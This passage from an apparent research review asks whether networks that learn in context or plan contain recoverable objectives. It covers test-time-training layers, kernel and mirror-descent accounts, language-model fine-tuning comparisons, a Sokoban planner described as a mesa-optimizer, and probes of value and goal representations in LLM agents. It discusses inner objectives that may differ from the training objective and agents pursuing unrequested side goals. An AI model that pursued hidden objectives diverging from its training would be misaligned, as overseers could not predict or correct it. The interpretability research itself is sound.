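Only the first two terms depend on the inner model. Hu's intervention removes the first term's gradient, leaving the inner-product loss on the normalized prediction. This effectively replaces the built-in loss with a different one, and perplexity rises by only about 3%.

The normalization explains why the two losses are so close. With its initial settings, it gives y an almost constant length, so ½‖y‖² has almost no gradient. During training, the network learns a separate scale for each coordinate, which lets the length vary. By the end, the removed part of the gradient was on average about a quarter the size of the whole gradient. The phrase "squared error of a linear model" in the designers' description therefore gives a misleading picture of the update, even though the code does contain a squared error.

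### Does linear attention rule out a loss?

Liu and colleagues conclude that TTT layers are learned linear attention and do not memorize key-value pairs. To test this further, they simplified both designs in stages until only standard linear attention remained. For the LaCT language model, this raised perplexity from 16.43 to 16.80. The best intermediate version, which updated only the last layer of the inner model, reached 15.93. These results are evidence against the idea that deeper inner models and more elaborate optimizers help by fitting the keys and values better.

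But showing that a layer is linear attention doesn't rule out a loss. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) reviews an older result that extends the link between gradient steps and linear attention to ordinary training. After training, a linear layer's output is its initial output plus linear attention over all its training data, with the inputs as keys and the error signals as values. This holds for the linear layers of an image classifier trained by gradient descent, even though its training clearly has a loss.

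Where the values come from matters more. In ordinary training, the error signal shrinks as the prediction approaches the target. With the inner-product loss, the value is ηv, so the update doesn't depend on how good the prediction already is.

The experiment with queries and keys is also weaker evidence than it looks. The built-in loss contains only keys and values, so changing the query changes how the network uses the fitted model, but not what the model is fitted to. The hand-chosen regression layer takes an exact gradient step, yet replacing its queries with keys would have no effect, because its key and query matrices were identical.

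Liu and colleagues have a better argument against retrieval. They plotted the queries and keys from a trained LaCT view-synthesis model, and the two formed clearly different groups. The layer fits its inner model to the keys but applies it to the queries, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a sensible output.

### What the built-in loss means

We can read these results in two ways. The first is that the built-in loss is only a convenient way for designers to invent an update rule, and the network learns during training to use whatever that rule computes. This reading explains why LaCT still works when the loss is reversed, and why minimizing the loss further doesn't improve its performance.

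On the second reading, the loss has a meaning only together with the learned keys and values. An ascent model then hasn't reversed its objective, because ascent with these values and descent with their negatives describe the same problem. Von Oswald and colleagues take a similar view in their *MesaNet* paper, writing that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers.

The second reading seems better supported, since the reversal experiment would come out the same whether or not the loss mattered. But on this reading, the inner-product loss, together with its keys and values, implies only that the layer adds a multiple of vkᵀ for each pair, which we could have said without mentioning a loss. Squared error also implies that the layer corrects its earlier predictions. Training networks with and without this correction, as in Hu's classifier and the MesaNet comparison, can show how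 much it helps.

We know LaCT's loss exactly, but a stronger inner optimizer does not make the model better at its task, contrary to what we would naturally predict. The first reading implies that when we have to infer a network's loss, we could be misled even if we recover it correctly.

If the second reading is right, a recovered loss is incomplete without the in-context training set, expressed in the network's own keys and values. Even the sign of the loss depends on that set. LaCT shows that Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, in which a planner minimizes the negative of a reward, can arise in practice. Someone who examined a descent model and an ascent model without the code could find the same computation in both. A network that developed its optimizer during training has no code that specifies which vector is the target and which is its negative.

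All of this applies to key-value losses, whose targets are internal features that training can change. Liu and colleagues exclude methods in which the inner loop learns from the final task loss, such as the error in predicting the next token. The regression transformers are also less ambiguous, because their prompts contain the targets and the training loss compares the answer with a true output. Such a network can reverse a sign internally, but it must reverse it again before it answers, as the hand-chosen layer did with its final multiplication by −1.

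## Has a loss been recovered from networks trained on other tasks or on language?

Nearly every network so far has solved linear regression or something close to it. Researchers have also proposed in-context losses for small transformers trained on curves, class labels and sequences of symbols, and a few have looked for one in pretrained language models. For the small transformers, researchers again chose a loss first, then checked whether training produced weights that descend it.

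### Squared error over functions

A linear model can't follow a curve, but attention with a nonlinearity can. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, kept the squared error but made it a loss over whole functions f:

L(f) = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

To take a gradient step here, we have to decide how correcting f at one input should change it at others. A kernel K(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are, settles this. The step is

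f(x) ← f(x) + r Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) K(xᵢ, x)

where r is the step size. This has the form of attention, with the errors as values and the kernel in place of the key-query product. If K(x, x′) is x·x′, it is the familiar linear step.

In the two-point problem, a linear kernel with r = 0.1 gives outputs of 0.9 for the query 3 and 3 for the query 10. The kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) with r = 1 gives 0.74 and almost exactly 0 for the same queries. Both results come from one step on the same loss, so we can't predict the outputs from the loss without knowing the kernel. The architecture mostly determines the kernel, because the designers choose the function that attention applies to its key-query products.

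Cheng and colleagues assumed that the loss L(f) was the squared error and derived the weights for gradient steps on it. They proved that these weights are a critical point of the training loss, provided that the layers can't change the inputs. The theorem also covers softmax attention, but softmax divides each step by the sum of the query's kernel values, so its steps only resemble gradient steps on L(f).

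Cheng and colleagues then trained three-layer networks on prompts with 30 examples. For each layer, they measured how far the key-query product was from a multiple of the identity, after correcting for the spread of the inputs. In most combinations of task and attention function, the distance kept falling toward zero. In a few, the distance for some matrices settled at about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means no resemblance. They could not tell whether training had got stuck or had found a different solution.

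Even a perfect match would be weak evidence for squared error. After the correction, the task treats every input direction alike, so we would expect many other losses to produce something close to the identity too. When Cheng and colleagues let the layers change the inputs, the networks did so, and the team left interpreting the resulting algorithm to future work.

### Class labels and cross-entropy

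Dragutinović and colleagues studied classification. Each prompt has 100 labelled points on a sphere and five hidden class directions, and every point gets the label of the nearest direction. The team took cross-entropy, which is also the training loss, as the in-context loss. They showed that one layer of softmax attention can then take a single kernel step from zero, which gives the classes the scores

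c Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x_query) / Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x_query)

Here yᵢ is a list with a 1 for the point's class and 0 for the others. The layer learns only two numbers, the constant c and the kernel width. The division makes the step smaller when the query has many close neighbours, which is often where several classes meet.

To test this, the team tuned the two numbers by grid search and compared the result with a trained layer on 512 new prompts. With inputs of five numbers, the tuned version and the trained layer had almost the same loss, confidence and probability for the correct class on each prompt. The trained weights also resembled the hand-chosen ones.

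This is good evidence for the formula, but not for cross-entropy over squared error. From zero, the cross-entropy step adds up the kernel values weighted by yᵢ − 1/5, while the squared-error step weights them by yᵢ. With the same step size, the resulting scores differ by the same amount for all five classes. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities that the final softmax computes from them, so both losses give exactly the same probabilities. As in regression, we would need a second step to tell the losses apart.

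The account is less general because some training runs in this work led to a different strategy, which the team calls elimination. The layer attends to the points *farthest* from the query and rules out their labels. An exponential that grows as inputs become less alike isn't a valid kernel, so the description as a kernel gradient step doesn't directly apply to this strategy.

The team also trained a network with an extra per-token layer on only 16 sets of class directions. Its accuracy on new sets rose, then slowly declined as the network memorized the 16. Near the peak, its attention weights resembled the gradient-step construction, with some noise, but by the end of training they no longer did. Someone who examined only the finished network would have missed the in-context loss it seems to have had earlier.

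### Why softmax normalizes the gradient

In the work on classification above, the softmax is a complication. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, found a loss for which it is exactly right. The labels are +1 or −1, and the loss for a linear classifier θ is

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ)

Its gradient is the average of −yᵢxᵢ exp(−yᵢ θ·xᵢ). Dividing the gradient by L makes the exponentials add up to one, just as softmax does. A softmax layer can therefore perform the update

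θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)/L(θ)

without any approximation, and it attends most to the examples that θ classifies worst. Zhang and Cao chose the exponential loss because it makes the mathematics cleaner. They call the update normalized gradient descent, but ∇L/L is also the gradient of log L, so we could equally call it plain gradient descent on log L. The ambiguity is harmless this time, since L and log L rank all classifiers in the same order.

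The network has a token reserved for θ, so we know where the implicit model is. Zhang and Cao trained a single layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent on L from a random θ, but the layer learned the normalized step instead. They suggest that transformers may learn algorithms that differ from the ones they are trained to imitate.

A less exciting explanation is that the layer merely takes about the same step as the teacher on a typical training prompt. A softmax layer of this form outputs a constant times a weighted average, so it can't scale its step by L as the teacher does. The paper's theorem puts the learned step size close to α exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the inputs, and exp(σ²/2) is roughly the value of L at the random starting points used in training. The layer and the teacher differ clearly only when the layer runs in a loop, because the teacher's steps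 shrink as L falls and the layer's don't.

In heat maps of the trained weights for three problem sizes, the two relevant blocks were close to multiples of the identity and everything else was close to zero. For the single layer, this pattern isn't informative, because the proof shows that training from zero weights always preserves it. Zhang and Cao also trained a 20-layer looped network to output the correct direction of θ, without a gradient-descent teacher. Its weights had a similar pattern, which is better evidence that the update suits the task.

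### Weighing earlier symbols

The losses so far all compare predictions with labels. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) considers sequences of symbols in which each new symbol depends on one of the previous m positions. The position g steps back is chosen with probability λ_g, and a table π then gives the probabilities of the next symbol. The table is the same for all sequences, so the network can store it in its weights, but λ varies between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the context.

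Their loss is the negative log-likelihood of the sequence:

L(λ) = −Σₜ log Σ_g λ_g π(yₜ₋g, yₜ)

The entries of λ must be positive and add up to one, and an ordinary gradient step could break this rule. Mirror descent avoids the problem by multiplying each λ_g by the exponential of minus the step size times its gradient, then rescaling. Starting from equal weights, one step makes λ_g proportional to

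exp(β × average responsibility of position g)

where β acts as a step size. The responsibility of a position for a symbol is the probability that the symbol came from there, if all positions were equally likely beforehand. For example, with two positions, average responsibilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and β = 2, the new weights are 0.69 and 0.31.

D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer transformer that does this exactly. The first layer computes the responsibilities, the second averages them and the third turns the averages into λ. Networks they trained from scratch predicted as well as the constructed one and had similar attention maps. In the trained networks, the first layer's attention matrix, after a softmax, resembled π.

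The match with π is more specific than an identity pattern. The table is arbitrary, so the network can only have learned it from the training data, and it appears inside the loss. This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to the stored-loss claim from the opening section. A possible intervention is to change one entry of the matrix in a trained network and check whether λ shifts as the altered loss predicts.

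The best prediction uses the average of all plausible λ, while this loss is lowest at the single most likely λ, so the network should not minimize it fully. On longer sequences, a few steps of mirror descent came closer to the best prediction than running it to convergence. A trained five-layer network performed about as well as two steps, and some runs did slightly better. D'Angelo and Flammarion claim only comparable performance, not that the network takes two steps. Stopping early helps the algorithm predict well here, so we shouldn't treat it as a failed attempt to minimize the loss.

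### Counting and recognizing

Transformers trained on a similar task can also learn a mechanism that researchers describe without referring to a loss. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. To find which internal connections mattered, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed.

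With many training chains, the network developed a "statistical induction head", which averages over all the states that followed the current one earlier in the sequence. With few chains, it instead developed a task recognition head, which pools information about neighbouring states into a single vector that identifies the chain. A later layer uses this vector to retrieve memorized transition probabilities. Copying the vector from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another made the network predict with the first chain's probabilities.

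The switch between counting and recognizing happened at about 94 chains. With somewhat more chains, networks first learned to count and then, with further training, to recognize. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 chains, the network would keep counting indefinitely.

We could still describe both mechanisms with a loss. The observed frequencies are the maximum-likelihood estimate of the transition probabilities, so the counting network behaves as if it minimized the negative log-likelihood over all possible tables. The recognizing network does something similar over only the tables it has memorized. But counting takes one averaging operation, with no gradient steps. The description also leaves out the most important difference, which is that only the counting network predicts well on a sequence from an unfamiliar chain. Gibson and colleagues could predict the effect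 of their intervention from the circuit, but could not have done so from the loss alone.

### Do language models fine-tune themselves?

Unlike all these networks, language models are not trained to solve one kind of problem from examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) nevertheless claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that language models learn in context by gradient descent.

Their argument leaves out the softmax and splits the attention sum into two parts, one from the query's own text and one from the demonstrations (the solved examples in the prompt):

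W₀q + Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (W₀ + Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

Dai and colleagues described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning because the demonstrations change W₀ in the same way a gradient step would. This is the general correspondence described earlier, so it doesn't identify a particular loss.

Their experiments did involve a specific loss, because they compared in-context learning with real fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, point out that likening the two is a much stronger claim than the one about regression transformers. The implicit model would be the language model itself, with over a billion weights and a gradient that depends on every layer, whereas in regression transformers it is a small linear map. Evidence against the claim about language models therefore does not count against the claim about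 regression transformers.

The test used GPT-like models with up to billions of weights and six text-classification datasets. For each question, the team recorded the attention output at the last token without demonstrations, with demonstrations in the prompt, and after fine-tuning on the demonstrations. They then computed the cosine similarity between the change due to the prompt and the change due to fine-tuning, and averaged it over layers. Random changes scored close to zero and the measured changes scored higher, which seemed to support the claim.

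Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected in *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-context by Gradient Descent?* that language models are sensitive to the order of their demonstrations, whereas a gradient step on all of them at once is not. Deutch and colleagues replied that gradient descent also depends on order if it takes the examples one at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. In the two-point problem, with steps of 0.1 from zero, taking (1, 1) first ends at w = 0.26 and taking (2, 1) first ends at 0.28, while a single step on both ends at 0.3. Order sensitivity therefore counts only against the version of the claim that uses all the examples in each step. Shen and colleagues also found that in-context learning and fine-tuning change the output probabilities of the language model LLaMA-7B in different ways.

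### What the similarity scores measured

Deutch and colleagues repeated the original comparison on a model with 1.3 billion weights and found problems with both similarity measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every attention output to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose the original output z has length 1, and prompting and fine-tuning each add an unrelated random vector of length √3. Both new outputs then have length 2, so after rescaling, each contains ½z. Subtracting z leaves −½z in both changes, which gives them a cosine similarity of ¼ even though the added vectors are unrelated. Without the rescaling, the model's average score fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

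The second measure compared attention patterns directly, and much of the agreement could come from what the patterns shared before any learning. Comparing only how the patterns changed lowered the average score from 0.435 to 0.267.

They also added a baseline that the original study lacked, a transformer with random weights. Such a network can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows has nothing to do with a learned optimizer. A second baseline kept the trained embeddings and normalization layers but had random weights elsewhere. These are the averages over the five datasets with results for all three networks:

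| Network | Similarity of changes in attention output | Similarity of changes in attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| trained embeddings only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, training made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. The results for attention patterns are less clear-cut than the paper's abstract suggests. The trained model scored highest on three of the five datasets and within 0.01 of the best on a fourth, so training does seem to bring the patterns closer. But a score of 0.22 is low and could have causes other than gradient descent.

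The network's structure also gives a reason to doubt the strong claim. The network runs in one direction, so during in-context learning the change at a layer can depend only on the layers before it, whereas in fine-tuning the gradient at a layer depends on the layers after it. Deutch and colleagues therefore tried a version of gradient descent where each layer predicts the next token and is updated using only the cross-entropy of that prediction. The average scores rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for patterns.

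This amounts to comparing two candidate losses on a language model, and the layer-by-layer loss did better. The improvement is hard to interpret because the new method also makes much larger updates, and the team used the same untuned settings for both methods. Deutch and colleagues say that irrelevant causes may explain the gain. The similarity of 0.167 is also far below the near-perfect alignment in the one-layer regression network.

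### A separate loss for every token

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) avoid similarity scores altogether in *Learning without training*, because their result is an exact identity. They consider an attention layer followed by a small network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a₀ be the attention output for the query alone and aₙ the output after n tokens of context. Then

W aₙ = (W + ΔW) a₀, with ΔW = W(aₙ − a₀)a₀ᵀ / ‖a₀‖²

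Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that reading the context has the same effect on this layer as removing the context and changing W. A follow-up, *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025), extends the result to the kind of block used in Google's Gemma models.

If we add the context one token at a time, the equivalent weights change with every token. Dherin and colleagues write each change as a gradient step of size 1/‖a₀‖² on its own loss:

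Lᵢ(V) = trace(Δᵢᵀ V), with Δᵢ = W(aᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ)a₀ᵀ

where V stands for the changing weights and W for the original ones. With single numbers, suppose that W is 2 and the attention output is 1 without context, 1.5 after the first token and 1.2 after the second. The losses are −V and 0.6V, and the equivalent weight goes from 2 to 3 to 2.4. The first token's loss favours a larger weight and the second token's loss a smaller one.

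We can't write down Lᵢ without aᵢ, the attention output that the loss is supposed to explain. The squared distance to a network's own output has the same defect. A loss that changes with every token isn't a problem in itself, because stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, also uses a different example at each step. But in stochastic gradient descent, a single formula such as ½(wxᵢ − yᵢ)² gives the loss for any example before the step happens.

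The losses are also linear, and as we saw earlier, any single step fits some linear loss. The identity holds for untrained networks as well as trained ones, so it isn't evidence that training has produced an optimizer. Dherin and colleagues found that the updates shrank as a small regression transformer processed more of its context, much as a converging optimizer's would. But attention computes an average, and each new item usually moves an average less than the one before.

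The changed weights also don't act as an implicit model in the earlier sense. In regression, one value of w answers every query, but here a₀ depends on the query, so another query can lead to different weights in the same context. For example, if that query's attention output is 2 without context and 2.2 with both tokens, the equivalent weight is 2.2 instead of 2.4. The identity helps explain how a prompt could stand in for a weight change, but a loss of this kind provides no evidence about the model's objective.

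Nobody seems to have recovered an in-context loss from a pretrained language model. The tests above either compare the model with fine-tuning on a loss that the researchers supplied or construct a loss from the model's own activations. The weaker claim, that some layers of a language model fit a small model to features of the context, is still largely untested. Deutch and colleagues suggest using the corrected similarity measures to test it. Researchers would first have to specify which features are the inputs, which are the targets, and where in the network the small model is. The designers of the regression experiments knew all of this in advance.

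## Can an objective be read from a network that plans its actions?

The in-context losses discussed so far score a fitted model or a prediction, but a planning network scores actions. It needs a transition model, which predicts where a sequence of actions leads, and a value function, which ranks the results. To recover the network's objective, we have to find what makes one plan rank above another.

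We can't compare the network's updates with a gradient as easily, because plans are discrete. A planner that always picks the highest-scoring plan would make the same choices if we doubled every score or applied any other increasing function, so its choices reveal only how it ranks plans. But plans are easier to test in one respect, because we can build situations where the best action depends on which of two candidate objectives the network has, then watch what it does.

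The training signal is different too. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward for each event, and training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. This reward corresponds to the training loss, and the network's own ranking of plans to the in-context loss.

### A network that learned to plan

The most detailed case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In training, the network earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for solving the level, and lost 1 point for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step. If no box leaves its target, solving a level with four boxes in n steps earns 14 − 0.1n points.

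The network is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. It solves more levels if it receives the opening position several times before its first move. In *Pacing outside the box*, researchers at the AI safety group FAR.AI reported that the network often walks in circles before it starts pushing. Giving it this extra time at the start eliminated 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. This suggests planning, but a commenter asked whether the extra time might allow more elaborate processing of the current position without any search.

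In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network to find out. The network has three convolutional layers that run three times per move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board.

The team inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 hold the plan. For example, a "box right" channel is strongly active on a square if the agent is going to push a box right from there. The network represents a path as a chain of such squares, each pointing to the next. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions.

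To check these labels, the team erased the channels' memory by replacing their activations with what the network would compute from the previous observation alone, starting from a blank state. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing the memory of a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

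They also tried to make the agent take a different action by editing the plan. Earlier work had done this with probes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, used them to find plans in a Sokoban network and to steer it by altering those plans. The table compares how often the edits succeeded when the team used their channel labels and when they used earlier probes:

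| Movements edited | Channel labels | Earlier probes |
|---|---|---|
| boxes | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |

The scores for the agent are lower partly because its channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the team did not filter out the cases when it was. For boxes, the probes did almost as well as the labels. The main advantage of the labels is that they let us read from the weights how one part of a plan affects another.

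### How a path grows and wins

The network extends some path fragments forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. Its convolutions lengthen each fragment one square at a time. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight. Walls and targets contribute negative activation, which stops the path from running through them.

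If a path hits a dead end, the negative activation spreads back along it and weakens it, which lets another branch take over. The team tested this on cases where a path's activation suddenly fell and a neighboring square had negative activation. Forcing the negative value to be positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels, but only 48.9% for the short-term ones, where negative activation also has other uses.

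When several directions are active on one square, each suppresses the others and only the strongest stays active. On a level with two equally good routes, the team removed the weights through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

The same activations represent the path and determine whether the network keeps it, so Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function", but they describe the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

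The network extends alternative plans, abandons some and keeps one, which is strong evidence that it searches. The objective of that search is less clear.

### The missing step cost

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations in the path channels don't capture a plan's length at all, even though the training penalty of 0.1 points per step might lead us to expect lower values for longer paths. The network still usually takes the shorter path, because a short path needs fewer extensions to connect a box to a target. Once a path has connected them, it suppresses the other paths.

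To separate length from speed, the team used a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They planted both routes in the network's starting activations, each missing two squares. Both reached the target, but the longer one won because it had more activation when it arrived. When the longer route was missing three squares instead of two, the shorter one won.

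The longer route takes six extra pushes and so loses 0.6 points, not counting any steps the agent needs to walk around the box at corners. A planner that compared the two paths' lengths would have avoided this mistake. The team concludes that the network prioritizes completing a valid plan quickly over finding a short one.

Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, has the same property. It explores every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the target. The algorithm only checks whether a path reaches the target and never compares lengths. The path it returns is still always a shortest one, because it explores nearer squares first.

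By this analogy, the preference for short paths is a property of the search procedure. More computation would probably not correct the choice in the planted example, because the winning route has already suppressed the shorter one. It might if the network were optimizing length and had not yet finished.

However, the step cost may still have shaped the network. Training only required the network to behave as if it valued short paths. A convolution with a small kernel moves information one square at a time, so any network of this type that extends paths step by step will tend to find short ones first. Training therefore put little pressure on the network to store path length as well. The preference for straight lines may also reflect the step cost, because the agent usually needs at least two extra steps to get behind a box and turn it, and so loses at least 0.2 points.

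Training the same architecture without a step cost would help settle this. If the straight-line weights and the preference for short paths stayed the same, the architecture would be the more likely cause. The team found similar path channels and extension weights in four more networks with different random starts, but all four had the same architecture.

The network may also take length into account in some places. Its second output, the critic, estimates the total future reward, which depends on the number of steps. The team thinks the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. The critic helps train the network but doesn't choose the moves. If we took it for the objective, we would probably recover a penalty for each step that plays no part when the network compares two paths. The agent also sometimes alternates between boxes in a way that saves distance, which the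 team can't yet explain. Their test with planted routes covers one box on one level, in a state the network would not normally reach.

Behaviour alone would have been a poor guide to the network's objective. The network sometimes pushes an easy box first and makes the level unsolvable. *Pacing outside the box* suggests that this may be rational given the penalty for each step, since solving fewer levels more quickly can earn more reward. But the network avoids some of these mistakes when it has more time to plan, so they could also come from a search that stopped too soon. In simpler tasks, behaviour may not distinguish between possible objectives at all. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post on the work that led to the Sokoban study, describes a network that solves mazes with only one path between any two points, so its behaviour can't show whether its objective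 favours short paths.

We could describe the Sokoban network's goal as reaching the target, or as reaching it by whichever path connects first. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking at mechanisms doesn't by itself distinguish a goal from a more finely specified version of it. For predicting the network, the simpler goal together with the search procedure seems better, because it lets us work out what would change if we gave the network a different search.

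### Values that an agent doesn't follow

In the Sokoban network, the numbers that resemble a value also influence the choice of action, but a probe can find values that don't. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for action values in three language models acting as agents. An action value measures how good the future will be if the agent takes that action now.

In one of their two tasks, an agent navigated a 5 × 5 grid with obstacles. It saw only the four cells next to it, but the prompt recorded everything it had seen. The team scored each move by the distance that would remain to the goal, treating unseen cells as free. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the model's activations, taken before it answered.

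The other task was WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The team let the model continue 40 times from each candidate click and averaged the final rewards. Their probe predicted which of two products was the better one to click.

The probes worked well, even at states in the grid where an obstacle made the straight-line direction wrong. But the models often chose a worse action than the one the probe ranked highest:

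| Model | Grid: model wrong, probe right | WebShop: model wrong, probe right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 39.8% |

The reverse, in which the choice was right but the probe was wrong, occurred in at most 1.8% of grid states and 12.7% of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues call the gap "value-policy dissociation".

They interpret it as a failure to use a value that the model has represented. That may be right, but the probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the model evaluates its actions. The team chose which value to look for and trained the probe on the correct answers. The activations also contain a detailed map of the grid. In the two models with the clearest figures, another linear probe recovered over 96% of the map's cells correctly. A hidden state with thousands of entries contains many combinations of map features,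 and some may track distance to the goal even if no later layer uses them as a value. A network with random weights would be a useful control, as it was for the comparison of in-context learning with fine-tuning.

If we treated the decoded value as the model's objective, we would predict its actions badly. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct move in about 41% of grid states. It reached the goal on 12.6% of maps and got into a loop on 81.2%. We could keep distance to the goal as the objective and treat a strong tendency to repeat moves as an error, but the probe gives us no reason to prefer this explanation to one in which the objective includes the repetition.

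### Why the probe's direction can fail to steer

Luo and colleagues also tested whether changing the decoded value changed the model's choice. They shifted the activations along the probe's direction by the amount that should produce a given change in value. This had little effect on the model's preferences. Larger shifts had more effect at some layers, but not consistently across tasks.

A small example shows how a value can be perfectly decodable without this kind of steering working. Suppose two activations are

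h₁ = v + n and h₂ = n

where v is how much better action A is than action B, and n is something unrelated, such as a habit of repeating the last move. The probe h₁ − h₂ reads v exactly. Now suppose that later layers choose A only if h₁ + h₂ is positive. If v = 1 and n = −1, the activations are 0 and −1. The probe correctly favours A, but the sum is −1, so the network chooses B.

Steering along the probe's direction adds some amount to h₁ and subtracts the same amount from h₂. This raises the probe's reading, but the sum of h₁ and h₂ stays at −1 whatever the amount. Adding 2 to h₁ alone makes the sum positive and changes the choice to A. The activations would change in the same way if v rose by 2 and n stayed the same.

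The team's alternative, Natural Value Transport, uses this second kind of direction. For the grid, they took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was free or blocked. They fitted a linear map from differences in decoded value to differences in activations, then used the map to construct edits. In later layers, these edits shifted preferences toward the better action more consistently than probe directions or random directions of the same size.

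Applying the edits during whole episodes also improved the results. On 100 test maps, the success rate rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. In WebShop, the average reward rose for all three models, with the largest gain for Qwen2.5-32B (from 0.358 to 0.452).

This shows that the edits can influence decisions, but not that the models normally decide by comparing values. Changing a cell from free to blocked also changes the model's representation of the map, so the edit may work partly by making the model represent an obstacle. A better test would change the value without changing that representation, although it is hard to see how to do that when the value depends on the map.

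These results support Sharkey and colleagues' advice to use probes only to suggest hypotheses. Researchers can then test a hypothesis about an objective by changing the candidate value and checking whether the network's choice changes by the right amount.

### Other goal representations in agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a similar gap in GPT-OSS-20B, using an agent that could see the whole grid. The researchers decoded a rough map from the agent's activations, including the approximate position of the goal, and worked out which moves would be best if that map were accurate. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid.

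They suggest that many mistakes come from a wrong map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is plausible, but in open areas two of the four possible moves can be optimal, so the 57.9% figure is hard to judge without a chance level. The moves also matched the real map slightly better than the decoded one. When the team edited activations to move the agent or the goal, single-layer edits at the positions where they had read the map had no effect. Only edits across all layers, at the grid's tokens or just before the answer, changed the choice of action.

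On some of the grids Arghal and colleagues tested, the key opened nothing, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. We can't yet say whether the key is a small second objective or a distraction. Varying the length of the detour would at least measure the preference, by showing how many extra steps the agent takes to get the key.

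Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, found that under 1% of the entries in a model's hidden state were enough to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. Setting these entries to zero in one layer at a time reduced accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Zeroing the same number of random entries barely changed accuracy. The model clearly depends on the selected entries, but it may use them for something other than estimating its success. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary and mention that these entries may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. Even an accurate estimate of success would not be an objective unless the model used it to choose what to do.

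*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest causal evidence for goals in language models. The researchers gave a 32-billion-parameter coding model a list of operations to program, such as checking a list for palindromes. They searched for attention heads whose outputs could make the model start a chosen operation in another programming language, and found 122. This tests whether the model uses the information in those outputs, whereas a trained probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Copying the heads' outputs from a Python program into a C++ program made the model carry out the same operation in up to 96% of cases, with code suited to C++.

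The model repeatedly reads the task description and compares it with the code written so far. It doesn't seem to store the goal once and carry it forward. When the team changed what a broader set of 250 heads read from the description, the model switched to the substituted operation about 94% of the time. Such an agent's goal is in the prompt rather than in the weights, which contain the means of finding and pursuing a goal.

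When the prompt only implied the task through examples, a description generated from the heads' outputs gave the right rule in 36.2% of cases, averaged over 39 tasks. Sen Sharma and colleagues can transplant an instruction about what to do next, but that instruction doesn't show how the model would choose between two outcomes if it could have only one.

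## Is the loss in the network, or only in our description of it?

The one-layer network from the 2022 preprint takes an almost exact gradient step on squared error without ever computing a squared error. Readers on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, soon disagreed about whether such a network contains an objective. The answer matters for two proposals for making AI systems safer, because both involve finding an objective inside a network.

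### A fixed routine or an optimizer?
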